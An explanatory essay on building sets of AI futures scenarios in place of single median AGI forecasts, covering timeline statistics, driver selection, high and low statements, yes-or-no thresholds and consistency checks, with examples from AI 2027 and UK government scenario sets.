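# Building sets of AI scenarios instead of a single median forecast

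## Median forecasts and scenario sets

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting accounts of the future that planners use side by side, in place of one central estimate. The oil company Shell popularized the practice in the early 1970s. Researchers now write scenario sets about artificial intelligence (AI), and informed people disagree by decades about when its largest changes will come. To build a set, planners choose the factors most likely to make one future differ from another, write down how each factor could turn out, combine those outcomes into consistent stories, and make sure the stories differ widely. Many AI forecasts instead reach the public as a single year, often a median.

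A *forecast* is an advance estimate, for example of the year in which an AI system will first match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Many people would call such a system artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. The forecast may be a single year or a *probability distribution*, which divides 100% of the probability among all the possible years. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by AI Futures Project, defines the two usual ways of reducing a distribution to a date. The median arrival date is the time by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, and the modal year is the year in which it is most likely to arrive. A *median case* is a future built from median values, and a *modal case* is the single most likely value or story, which can still be improbable.

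Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a member of that group, has published his own distribution for this question, which the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will be reached by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

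A *driver* is a factor whose value distinguishes one future from another. For this question, the drivers might include the growth of computing power and the extent to which AI speeds up AI research. A *scenario* gives an outcome for every driver and a *storyline*, which explains how the present leads to those outcomes. A very small scenario set might contain two short scenarios. In one, investment holds up, AI systems take over most AI research by 2028, and the milestone comes in 2029. In the other, investment collapses in 2028, research slows, and the milestone comes in the 2050s.

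### What a single year leaves out

Suppose a forecaster thinks the milestone will come either soon, through current methods, or much later, after some new idea. She spreads 45% of her probability evenly over the four years 2027–2030 and 55% evenly over the sixteen years 2045–2060. Her cumulative probability is 45% at the end of 2030, five points short of the median. Each late year holds about 3.4 points, so her median falls in the middle of 2046. Then some strong results persuade her to move ten points from the late cluster to the early one. Each early year now holds 13.75 points, so her cumulative probability passes 50% in August 2030, and her median is about sixteen years earlier than before.

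| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 2027–2030 | 45% | 55% |
| Probability of 2045–2060 | 55% | 45% |
| Median | mid-2046 | August 2030 |
| Mean | early 2042 | late 2039 |
| Likeliest single years | 2027–2030, 11.25% each | 2027–2030, 13.75% each |

The mean moves much less than the median, but in both versions it falls in a period to which she gives no probability. The median can also stay the same when her forecast changes a lot. If she moved the original 45% from 2027–2030 to 2041–2044, her median would still be mid-2046, even though everyone would have fourteen more years to prepare in the early case.

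Real forecasts rarely have an empty gap in the middle. Ord compares distributions that Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, gave in 2023 for the automation of remote work, and all three have one hump and a long right tail. The median can still jump with that shape. As a rule of thumb, if a forecaster moves a small amount of probability from after the median to before it, the median shifts by that amount divided by the probability per year around the median, so the shift is large where that probability is low. For example, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 in 2018, and 40% in early 2020. The AI Futures Project translates these, with some hesitation, into medians of about 2070 and about 2050, so a change of ten percentage points corresponds to a shift of about twenty years.

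The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND. That is thirteen years earlier than the median in a survey taken one year before. Readers can't tell from the two medians alone whether the respondents changed their minds a lot or a little. Sarma and colleagues also report that the framing of a question can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

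The median has some advantages. Unlike the mean, it does not depend on how far into the future the tail stretches, so a forecaster does not have to choose between 2100 and 2300 for scenarios in which progress stalls. It also makes it easier to compare forecasts over time. The AI Futures Project tracks its members' changing views by their medians because it has more past data for the median than for any other statistic. Ord, who argues for quoting the whole distribution, grants that the median is often a better single number than the mode, but he thinks almost everyone who is told "four years" will hear "between three and five". He prefers to divide Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential terms. This puts 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still, so a government that planned only for the most likely term would be planning for about a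 third of the probability.

### Why the average world is unlikely

The problem grows when a forecast covers several drivers at once, such as computing power, algorithmic efficiency, investment, the automation of AI research, regulation and the pace of adoption. If each of these six has a one-half chance of ending up in its middle range, and they are independent, the chance that all six do so is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64 (about 1.6%). In 57 cases out of 64, at least two drivers end up outside their middle ranges. A single scenario that puts every driver in its middle range would therefore be very unlikely to occur.

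The all-average world is still the most likely single combination if the remaining half of each driver's probability divides equally between "high" and "low". It has one chance in 64, against one in 4,096 for the world in which every driver is high, so someone allowed only one scenario has a reason to choose the average one. Treating the drivers as independent also understates the average world's chance, since investment and computing power, for example, tend to rise together. If all six drivers always landed in their middle ranges together, the average world would have a one-half chance. The figure of one in 64 therefore only illustrates how fast joint probabilities shrink, and the true figure depends on how closely the drivers move together.

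A related effect appears in quantitative models. Besides the median and the mode, the AI Futures Project lists a third summary statistic: the date its model produces when every input parameter is set to its median. This date sometimes differs significantly from the median of the model's Monte Carlo simulations, which repeatedly draw the parameters at random and record the resulting dates. For example, suppose a milestone requires two independent breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance of coming by 2030. Setting both inputs to their medians gives 2030, but there is only a 25% chance that both breakthroughs will have come by then, so the actual median is later.

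Storylines can go wrong in the same way when an author picks the most likely event at every step. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, explains the problem in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for any given month is that nothing strange happens. A two-year story built this way has no strange events. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one in 24 months is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the story is calmer than most of the futures it is meant to represent.

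### The year in *AI 2027*

Lifland was talking about *AI 2027*, a long narrative forecast that he, Kokotajlo and three co-authors published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems go during 2027 from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Some press coverage implied that the authors were confident of the year. Other people have wondered whether 2027 was their median or their mode.

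When work on the first draft of AI 2027 began in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By February 2025 his median had moved to 2028, and it was still 2028 when the scenario was published, while Lifland's was 2031. The AI Futures Project now refers to 2027 as its old *modal* prediction, and Lifland told AXRP that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one. He said the story wasn't moved to 2028 or 2029 as the medians changed because that would have been a lot of work. The date was therefore one author's median when drafting began and had become a mode by publication, but it was never a confident prediction of a particular year.

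The text was easy to misread. It includes the words "roughly our median guess", which appear in the copy that Manuel, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, posted there. But the words refer to the speed of the transition within 2027, not to the choice of year. The authors thought the transition could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

For this kind of question, it is normal for the mode to be some years earlier than the median. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses forecasts from two public prediction platforms, Metaculus and Manifold. Both curves peaked in or at the very end of 2027 and had their medians in 2031. The possible dates start at the present and have no upper limit, so the curves have a long right tail, which makes the median later than the peak.

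The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. According to the group, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's output at median parameters. The articles also presented that output as Kokotajlo's view, although the model's website displayed Lifland's parameters by default. The comparison therefore mixed two statistics and two people's forecasts. The newspapers were right that both forecasters expected AGI later than before, but their comparison could not measure how much later. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have since become slightly shorter.

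### Forecasting the world before the date

*Key World Indicators in AI Forecasting* (2026) argues that one should first forecast which world we are in. In the two-cluster example, the forecaster expects the milestone before 2031 if current methods suffice, and in the late 2040s or the 2050s if they do not. Mid-2046 is a poor summary of both accounts, since it is far too late for the first and early even for the second, so it is more useful to find out which account is true.

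New evidence also first changes the odds between the early and late worlds. Suppose she sees a result that is twice as likely in the early world as in the late one. Her odds go from 45:55 to 90:55, which raises the probability of the early world from 45% to 62%. This is a moderate response to moderate evidence, but it moves her median from 2046 to the spring of 2030, which may look like an overreaction to anyone following only the median. Sarma and colleagues recommend something similar when they ask planners to set concrete triggers for reassessment in advance. For instance, planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer-timeline scenarios if AI systems come to complete multiweek software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

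One reply is that a full probability distribution already avoids the problem. The forecaster's distribution over years is 0.45 times the early cluster plus 0.55 times the late one, so publishing the whole curve also publishes the odds on each world. On this view, the mistake is reducing the curve to one number. Ord's position is similar. He wants people to hold "broad timelines", with a distribution as wide as the lasting disagreement among experts, and to plan across all of it.

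This seems to answer the charge that probabilistic forecasts hide the possibility of early arrival, but it is a less convincing reason to do without scenarios. A distribution over arrival years covers one variable, and two worlds that reach the milestone in 2035 may have little else in common. In one, a few companies might hold the technology under loose rules, while in the other it is cheap, widespread and heavily regulated. A ministry would need different plans for the two. A joint distribution over all the drivers would in principle separate them, but six drivers with three levels each give 729 combinations, too many for a planning team to think through. A scenario set narrows these to a handful. This leaves out most of the combinations, and without probabilities planners cannot tell how likely the omitted ones are.

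### Scenarios for preparing and scenarios for predicting

Scenario planning gained prominence at Shell because it had managers think through an oil crisis before one happened, and accuracy had little to do with it. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), a paper on automating the method, recounts the episode. In the early 1970s, the company's planning group drew up scenarios about oil supply and the revenues of producer states, ranging from one in which producers restricted supply to one in which no crisis occurred and growth continued. When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a storyline of disruption. The planners had not predicted the embargo in any ordinary sense, because a set that includes both a crisis and the absence of one will roughly match almost any outcome.

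Abdelwahed and colleagues call a scenario plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely. They treat all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible and do not rank them. They also ask that each scenario challenge what the organisation expects, and that the scenarios differ in structure instead of being variations on one base case. The OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* contrasts scenarios with methods such as Delphi, which polls experts in several rounds to forecast a likely outcome. A scenario can be useful for contingency planning even if its probability is low. Sarma and colleagues at RAND would like governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI as military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how probable it is.

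Planners cannot ignore probability altogether, because money and staff are limited. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. She would be irresponsible to act as if it won't erupt, but how much she spends on evacuation should surely depend on whether the chance is 20% or 0.2%. Ord wants governments to give the early arrival of advanced AI more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it, but they would still need to estimate that probability first.

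A scenario meant to predict should therefore come with a probability and be checked against events, while one meant to prepare should be judged by whether the people who used it made better decisions. *AI 2027* mixes the two purposes. On the largest points, such as the timeline and the role of government, the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. They also wrote two endings, one in which the leading company races on and one in which it slows down, though they considered the race more probable. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted to see what success would look like, and that a single ending might have made them seem more certain than they were. For some time they tried to write a good ending in which developers had much longer than a few months to make their AI systems safe, but they could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. Lifland counts that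 failure among the valuable results of the exercise.

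## Choosing drivers and writing a high and a low statement for each

A team that lists everything likely to shape AI over the next five years will soon have dozens of factors, from chip supply to public opinion. Only a few can become drivers, because each added driver at least doubles the number of possible combinations.

Teams usually build the long list of factors from published research, interviews and workshops. RIVM, the Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, suggests in its foresight guide searching under six headings: demographic, economic, social-cultural, technological, environmental and political. Teams then rate each factor on its importance to the question and the uncertainty of its outcome. In *Future scenarios of palliative care in health system of Iran*, 17 experts scored each factor from 1 to 10 on both. The researchers plotted the scores, kept the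 factors that were high on both, and grouped them into two key uncertainties.

An important but fairly predictable factor still belongs in the scenarios, as background they all share. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for civil servants to test their policies against. AI capabilities improve in all five, but at different speeds.

RIVM also asks raters to separate uncertainty about what will happen from disagreement about what would be desirable. For example, the number of teenagers who will use AI companions in 2030 is a possible driver, but whether they should use them is a question of values, which people can discuss once the scenarios exist.

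The ratings depend on what an organisation wants to learn. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the five scenarios to its own work, it assumed high AI capability because it mainly wanted to know how the health system would deploy advanced AI. This left more room for drivers such as access and adoption. But the department then used only the three scenarios with advanced AI, so it could not test how its plans would fare if progress slowed.

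### Removing causes and consequences

Some factors score high on both counts but add little because they mostly repeat another factor on the list. Suppose the list includes chip supply, the automation of AI research and job losses. A chip shortage slows AI research, and weaker AI systems replace fewer workers. If the team varied all three factors separately, many of the combinations would contradict these effects or describe nearly the same scenario. A factor is *upstream* if it matters mainly through its effect on another factor on the list, and *downstream* if it mainly follows from others.

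The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, used this distinction in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*, its 2025 scenario set for policymakers. It started with 25 parameters, its word for drivers. A parameter qualified if a change in it would alter a major decision, for instance by redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping an international agreement. The centre then kept the nine parameters that it thought most independent of each other:

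- AI agents that can do economically useful work
- automated AI research and development (R&D)
- guardrails against misuse
- alignment methods that still work when humans can no longer judge an AI system's output
- a narrow American lead over China
- a clear front-runner among developers
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run
- escalating rivalry between the United States and China
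- a multilateral safety agreement

The centre's published tables account for 22 of the 25 parameters: these nine, ten removed as upstream and three removed as downstream. One upstream parameter was the "data wall", the point at which developers run short of good text to train on. The centre reasoned that the data wall matters because it would probably keep developers from automating AI research. A global economic crisis would also make that automation less likely by cutting funding, and a chip shortage would do so by limiting the size of training runs. A single driver, automated AI R&D, can therefore represent all three. An author can still use a removed upstream factor to explain why a driver turned out as it did. For example, the centre dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan as a parameter, but an invasion of Taiwan disrupts the chip supply in its scenario "Hot War".

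The three downstream parameters were rapid uptake of AI, job losses and a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The centre thought the number of users would depend on what AI systems can do, who develops them, how well their guardrails work and how intensely developers compete. It thought job losses would depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work, which the driver for automated AI R&D partly covers.

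These classifications are debatable. The centre itself considers an arms race without automated AI R&D unrealistic, so the rivalry parameter is also partly a result of another of the nine. Adoption is harder to classify. The Government Office for Science treats both adoption and labour displacement as drivers. It generally assumes that more capable systems will be used more widely, but accepts that adoption could be low despite high capability if access is limited or if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persist. Two of its scenarios have equally slow progress in capability but quite different levels of adoption. The Centre for Future Generations also notes in its background research that use varies widely despite rapid technical progress.

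A team can settle such cases by asking how uncertain it would still be about adoption if it knew how capable AI systems would be in 2030. If the answer is "hardly at all", the team can drop adoption as a driver. For most questions about employment or public services, a lot of uncertainty would remain, so the Government Office for Science's choice to include adoption suits its readers better. Leaving adoption out matters less in a set mainly about misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

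A *cross-impact matrix* makes these judgements easier to inspect. The team scores how strongly each factor affects every other, then adds up each row and column. The scores below are illustrative and range from 0 (no effect) to 3 (strong effect).

| Effect of the row on the column | Chip supply | Capability | Adoption | Job losses | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | – | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
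| Capability | 1 | – | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Adoption | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 5 |
| Job losses | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Effect of others on it | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | |

Chip supply affects other factors more than they affect it, so it is upstream. Job losses depend heavily on the other factors and have almost no effect on them, so they are downstream. *Four Futures for Occupational Safety and Health* scored eight drivers this way and considered removing any that were strongly influenced by the others but had little influence of their own. The matrix alone isn't enough to decide which drivers to remove. An employment ministry would keep job losses whatever their totals, because it has to plan for them.

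### Rules for writing a pair

Once a team has a driver, it writes two statements about where that driver could stand at the target date. This step is a standard part of *intuitive logics*, a workshop method for building scenarios. *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the “Intuitive Logics” method*, by Wright, Bradfield and Cairns, divides the method into eight stages. The team first agrees on an issue and a date, then lists "driving forces" and groups them into clusters of causes and effects. In one example, interest rates, land zoning, funding for developers and confidence in the housing market all affect the "level of growth in inner city housing". In the fourth stage, the team defines two extreme but plausible outcomes for each cluster. It then chooses the two clusters with the most impact and uncertainty, and their outcomes form the basis of four scenarios.

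Clustering handles upstream factors well, because the causes stay inside the cluster and only their joint outcome becomes a driver. It also means defining the outcomes before choosing the drivers, whereas in the two AI scenario sets the drivers were chosen first. This order helps because a team can't easily judge how uncertain a factor is until it has written down how far apart the outcomes could be. For example, a team may rate public trust in AI as highly uncertain and then find that its two statements barely differ. The drawback is that the team writes pairs of statements for many clusters that it will discard.

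A driver needs a neutral name. Wright and his colleagues' examples begin with words such as "level of" or "extent of", whereas a name like "AI boom" already implies an outcome. The high and low statements must describe the same thing at the same date. For example, they could give different figures for the share of new software that AI writes in December 2030, since only one figure can be right. "By 2030, AI writes most software" and "by 2030, strict rules hold AI back" don't work as a pair because both could be true.

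The extremes should be plausible outcomes, not absolute limits. Few ministries would learn much by planning for a world in which nobody uses AI in 2030. One end also should not be simply good and the other bad, because readers will then treat one scenario as a target and the other as a warning, and may not prepare properly for either. The Government Office for Science follows this rule in its driver for distribution and model access. At the high end, AI is affordable and many countries compete at the frontier. The scenario "Open Frontier", which is at this end, has broad economic opportunity but also widespread malicious use, because criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. The rule is harder to follow for security, because few readers would want AI systems that evade human control.

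### The statements in *AI Scenarios 2030*

The Government Office for Science uses six drivers, which it calls critical uncertainties. It scores each from 1 to 5 and describes both ends of the scale. The table summarises three of these pairs of descriptions.

| Driver | Score of 1 in 2030 | Score of 5 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Constraints slow progress. AI automates many digital tasks but is not fully reliable and has trouble with long, open-ended work. It helps scientists but makes no breakthroughs on its own and does not keep learning after release. | Progress speeds up. AI surpasses experts in almost all cognitive abilities, learns from its mistakes, makes breakthroughs and works with people and other AI systems. |
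| Adoption | People and firms use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and in certain sectors, and they limit its autonomy. | People and firms use AI throughout the economy and daily life, and give it wide access and autonomy. |
| Labour displacement | AI replaces some roles but mostly assists workers, and many new roles appear. | AI mostly replaces workers, in large numbers, and fewer new roles appear. |

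The original table labels the two ends "minimum" and "maximum", which are easy to misread as absolute limits. The Government Office for Science warns that they are not. A score of 1 on capability still means AI systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and a score of 1 on adoption still means widespread use. The office deliberately left out a world with no progress, so an official who read 1 that way would be planning for the wrong case. "Slow Burn", the scenario with the least disruption, has an adoption score of 1 because the office considers its level of use the lowest plausible one for 2030.

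Each statement also combines several claims, and some could prove true while others prove false. For example, AI systems in 2030 might make mathematical breakthroughs on their own but learn nothing after release. They would fit part of the high statement on capability and part of the low one. A score of 3 would not distinguish them from systems that are moderately good at everything. The pair also mixes the pace of progress with the level it reaches. Progress could slow after a very fast start and still leave AI systems far ahead of where a steady pace would have taken them.

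A similar split occurs in the office's own scenarios. The adoption statements combine how widely people use AI with how much autonomy they give it. In "Open Frontier", use remains skewed towards digital industries, as in the low statement, but firms often give AI considerable access and autonomy, as in the high one. The office scores adoption in this scenario as 3. A world in which every firm used AI under tight supervision could also get a 3, but a regulator would face very different problems there.

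The displacement pair's claims about new roles don't match the scores. Its low statement includes many new roles and its high statement includes fewer. But only a limited number of new roles emerge in "Slow Burn", which scores 1, while many emerge in "Take-Off", which scores 5, though only half of the workers who lose their jobs in that scenario find new ones. The scores follow the number of workers that AI replaces, not the number of new roles.

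The three middle scores have no descriptions, so it is hard to check whether the office applies them consistently. "Augmented Growth" and "Take-Off" both score 4 on adoption, but around half of businesses have adopted AI in the first and most use it in the second. "Slow Burn" scores 3 on distribution and model access in the account of that scenario, but 2 in an annex on changes since the previous edition.

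Long statements still help an author imagine a whole world, and a separate driver for every claim would produce far too many combinations. One remedy is to let a single claim determine the score and treat the others as illustrations. Another is to split a driver when its parts could easily move in different directions. For example, the office's previous scenario set included labour displacement in adoption. After comments from peer reviewers, the office separated the two, so a scenario can now have widespread use of AI without mass layoffs.

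### Yes-or-no thresholds

The Centre for Future Generations scores each of its nine parameters as 1 if the world has crossed a set threshold and 0 if it hasn't. Automated AI R&D gets a 1 if AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, even if nobody has deployed them to do it. A multilateral safety agreement gets a 1 if it binds at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China. Powerful open-weight models get a 1 if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations in a training run.

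A yes-or-no threshold makes it easier for two people to agree in 2030 on what happened, and a forecaster can give it a probability. But if the threshold is a speed-up of three times, a speed-up of 2.9 times counts as a "no", just like no speed-up at all, while three times and a hundred times both count as "yes". A planner also learns from the "no" side only that something failed to happen, not what the world is like instead, so it isn't a low statement in the usual sense.

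Some thresholds are also hard to observe. An outsider can count a treaty's signatories, but would find little evidence of a speed-up that a company could achieve and hasn't tried. RIVM's guide advises teams to link abstract concepts to real-world indicators and to look for proxies where no direct measure exists. The centre's proxy is RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven AI research tasks on which 0 is the starting solution and 1 is a strong reference solution. The best AI system scored 0.75 in 2024. Teams can use the scores to compare scenarios, but a benchmark score is only loosely related to how much faster a whole laboratory would work.

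A small slip in a definition can reverse the meaning of a yes-or-no driver. The centre defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year in its list of parameters, but describes the same parameter as a lead of at least one year when explaining which combinations it rejected. This swaps the meanings of 1 and 0.

Numerical thresholds can also become outdated quickly. The centre set its threshold for a powerful open-weight model at only about 2.2 times its estimate for the largest training run completed in 2024, which was 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also cites an estimate that runs of 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030. An open model just above the threshold would then have used one hundredth of the computation of the largest feasible run, and "powerful" might no longer describe it. A relative threshold, such as "no more than six months behind the best closed model", would stay meaningful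 for longer.

The centre's threshold for rapid uptake was one billion weekly users of AI systems. In its background research from early 2025, ChatGPT had 400 million. By October 2025 it had 800 million, according to the Government Office for Science, after doubling about every seven months. At that rate, ChatGPT alone would have passed a billion just over two months later. Another of the original 25 parameters was the result of the November 2024 American presidential election, which took place during the project. Teams can limit such problems by recording the current value next to each threshold and setting a date to review both.

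### Turning "AI adoption" into a measurable pair

A forecaster can combine the two approaches by writing a high and a low statement and attaching a number to each. If she starts with "AI adoption is limited" and "AI adoption is widespread", she first has to decide what to count. The Centre for Future Generations collected several figures from around 2023 and 2024. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5% of EU enterprises used AI, while a survey by the research firm Strand Partners found that 33% of EU businesses had adopted it. In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 65% of organisations reported regular use of generative AI. The surveys covered different organisations and used different questions, so a forecast of "60% adoption" could have come true in 2024 or still be far away, depending on the measure.

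She chooses the share of UK firms that tell the Office for National Statistics they use AI, and sets the date at December 2030. The Government Office for Science puts the share at around one in four in 2026, more than double its level in late 2023. If it rose from 12% to 25% in two and a half years, the odds that a firm uses AI were multiplied by about 2.4, from 12:88 to 25:75. She works with odds because a percentage can't keep doubling without passing 100%. If the odds keep growing at the same rate for another four and a half years, they rise about fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.67, which is a share of about 62%.

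To get a range from the trend, she considers what could slow adoption, such as legal liability, unreliable systems or public opposition, and what could speed it up, such as falling prices. If the logarithm of the odds grew at a third of its recent rate, the share would be about 36%. At 1.6 times the recent rate, it would be about 81%. She rounds these figures and decides they match her 10th and 90th percentiles.

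| | Low statement | High statement |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | AI adoption is limited. | AI adoption is widespread. |
| Measurable version | In December 2030, 35% of UK firms report using AI. | In December 2030, 80% of UK firms report using AI. |
| Her probability of a more extreme result | 10% below 35% | 10% above 80% |

The choice of percentiles is a compromise. If the low and high statements are set at the 25th and 75th percentiles, half of all outcomes would fall outside the range. At the 1st and 99th, almost none would, but few people can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and the storylines become harder to believe. The 10th and 90th percentiles still leave out one outcome in five, and six independent drivers would all end up within their ranges only about 26% of the time.

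Her pair covers only how many firms use AI. The Government Office for Science reports that in firms that have adopted AI, fewer than a third of employees use it, so 80% of firms could use AI in 2030 while most of their staff did not. If depth of use matters to her question, she should write another pair about the share of employees who use AI. Autonomy also needs its own measure. The UK's AI Security Institute has studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools, and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, it increasingly found new finance interfaces with high autonomy. The share of new interfaces at the top levels could serve as a rough indicator, though it reflects which tools are available better than how firms use them.

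### Ranges that are too narrow

Her range could still be too narrow, perhaps partly because of how the request was worded. Guides to intuitive logics recommend asking for "plausible" extremes, on the assumption that people think more broadly about what is plausible than about what is probable. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) on 264 people with university degrees or equivalent qualifications. The participants saw diagrams of the causes of COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, along with the current figures. They then gave a high and a low value for six or twelve months ahead. The researchers asked some for "probable" values, some for "plausible" values and some for "surprising" ones.

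For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was £66,000–£85,000 with "probable", £83,000–£100,000 with "plausible" and £174,000–£213,000 with "surprising", depending on whether participants saw a simple or a complex diagram. "Surprising" also produced significantly wider ranges for COVID-19 deaths, although the effect was smaller and the answers varied enormously. "Plausible" gave slightly wider ranges than "probable" for house prices, but the two did not differ significantly for deaths. The diagram's complexity made no significant difference for either prices or deaths.

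The participants worked alone and were not experts on either subject, so a workshop of specialists might respond differently. A wider range is also not necessarily better, since anyone can widen a range by naming absurd figures. But the result is a reason to doubt that the word "plausible" does much to make people consider a wider range of outcomes. The Government Office for Science used the word when it defined the ends of its original scales as plausible but extreme outcomes. A team could ask for surprising values first, then discuss which it can explain, and finally settle on percentiles.

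Wright and colleagues describe a slower procedure they call backwards logic. Participants imagine an extreme result, list what could cause it, and then ask whether the result could plausibly be more extreme. If so, they look for causes again, and if not, they have to write down why. The forecaster could try this on her figure of 80%. Suppliers might build AI into the accounting and email programs that nearly every firm already uses, so that 95% of firms could truthfully say in a survey that they use AI, even if their work had hardly changed. She would then have to raise her high statement or choose a measure that excludes this kind of use.

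## Combining the statements into consistent storylines

If a team has a high and a low statement for each of k drivers, it can combine them in 2ᵏ ways. Three drivers give eight combinations and six give 64. The Centre for Future Generations uses nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512. The Government Office for Science scores its six drivers from 1 to 5, which in principle allows 15,625 combinations. Many of these would be self-contradictory or barely differ from one another.

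Weimer-Jehle (2023), in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis*, doubts that experts can combine more than a few drivers well if they ignore the list and write whichever scenarios seem most natural. Herman Kahn, who created the modern scenario concept, favoured this intuitive approach because he thought formal techniques got in the way. But ten drivers can influence one another in 90 ways. If about half of these influences matter, an author has to keep some 45 in mind, but the psychologist George Miller concluded in 1956 that people can reliably handle only about seven interacting elements at once. Ten drivers with three outcomes each also form about 59,000 combinations, so a group that stops after a few good ideas can't know what it missed.

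### Two-driver grids and high–low pairs

A common shortcut, used in intuitive logics, is the *two-driver grid*. The team combines the high and low statements of its two chosen drivers and writes one scenario for each of the four combinations. The resulting set is easy to remember. If a ministry chose capability and adoption, for example, the set would include the awkward cases in which AI systems are very capable but few people use them, or the reverse.

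The grid leaves the other drivers mostly unspecified. The Government Office for Science uses four others: access to models, security, labour displacement and global cooperation. If each can take two values, an author could complete each cell in 16 ways, but writes only one. If cooperation is good in the only scenario with high capability and high adoption, the ministry never sees how its plans would work in a similar world where countries refuse to cooperate. This matters less if the two chosen drivers largely determine the others.

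A grid can also help readers compare scenarios built in another way. In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place the Centre for Future Generations' five finished scenarios on a chart with two axes, the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is. They warn that neither axis is precisely defined and that the positions are approximate. The centre had already worked with nine parameters, so the chart didn't limit what it could consider.

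A *high–low pair* is simpler still, with every driver high in one scenario and low in the other. An electricity company estimating the range of possible demand from data centres may need little else, because most of its drivers push demand in the same direction. For most other questions, the pair leaves out too much. In the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off", capability and labour displacement are high, while security, cooperation and access to models are low, so neither an all-high nor an all-low scenario would resemble it. If a policy works in one scenario of the pair and fails in the other, the team also can't tell which of the six differences is responsible.

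### Deleting impossible pairs

*Morphological analysis* starts from the complete list of combinations and removes the inconsistent ones. The team checks whether each outcome of each driver could occur in the same world as each outcome of every other driver. If two outcomes are incompatible, the team deletes every combination that contains both. When all drivers have two outcomes, ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the list.

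Checking pairs of outcomes instead of whole combinations leaves the team with far fewer judgements to make. Nine drivers with two outcomes each form 512 combinations but only 144 pairs. Ten drivers with three outcomes each form about 59,000 combinations but only 405 pairs. Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that the check also helps to clarify definitions. Two people who disagree about whether high adoption is compatible with low capability may discover that one was counting firms that use AI and the other was thinking of the work it does for them.

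Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three reasons for deleting a pair of outcomes: they contradict each other by definition, they are very unlikely to occur together, or the team excludes the pair on normative grounds. He advises teams to use normative exclusions with care and to label them clearly. He also says that the check can reduce a typical list by 90% or even 99%.

Pairwise checks can miss contradictions that involve three drivers. Suppose the supply of AI chips stays flat. Developers could still do much larger training runs if few people used AI, and many more people could use AI if training runs stayed small. With more chips, training runs and use could both grow. Each pair of outcomes is therefore possible, but flat supply, much larger training runs and much heavier use could not all happen unless chips or software became far more efficient.

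The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used morphological analysis for its first AI scenarios. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the team grouped 27 smaller uncertainties into five drivers and wrote two extreme outcomes for each. It admitted that this was "an unrealistically binary simplification", but it needed a manageable list, and it added the detail back later when drafting the storylines. The team tested each outcome against those of the other drivers and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, reducing the 32 possible combinations to 13.

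A few judgements about which outcomes are incompatible can rule out most combinations. Suppose there are five drivers with two outcomes each, giving 32 combinations. If one outcome of the first driver is incompatible with one outcome of the second, that same outcome of the second is incompatible with one of the third, and so on up to the fifth, these four incompatible pairs leave 13 combinations. GO-Science may have excluded different pairs, but a team should publish its exclusions because one questionable judgement can remove eight of the 32 scenarios.

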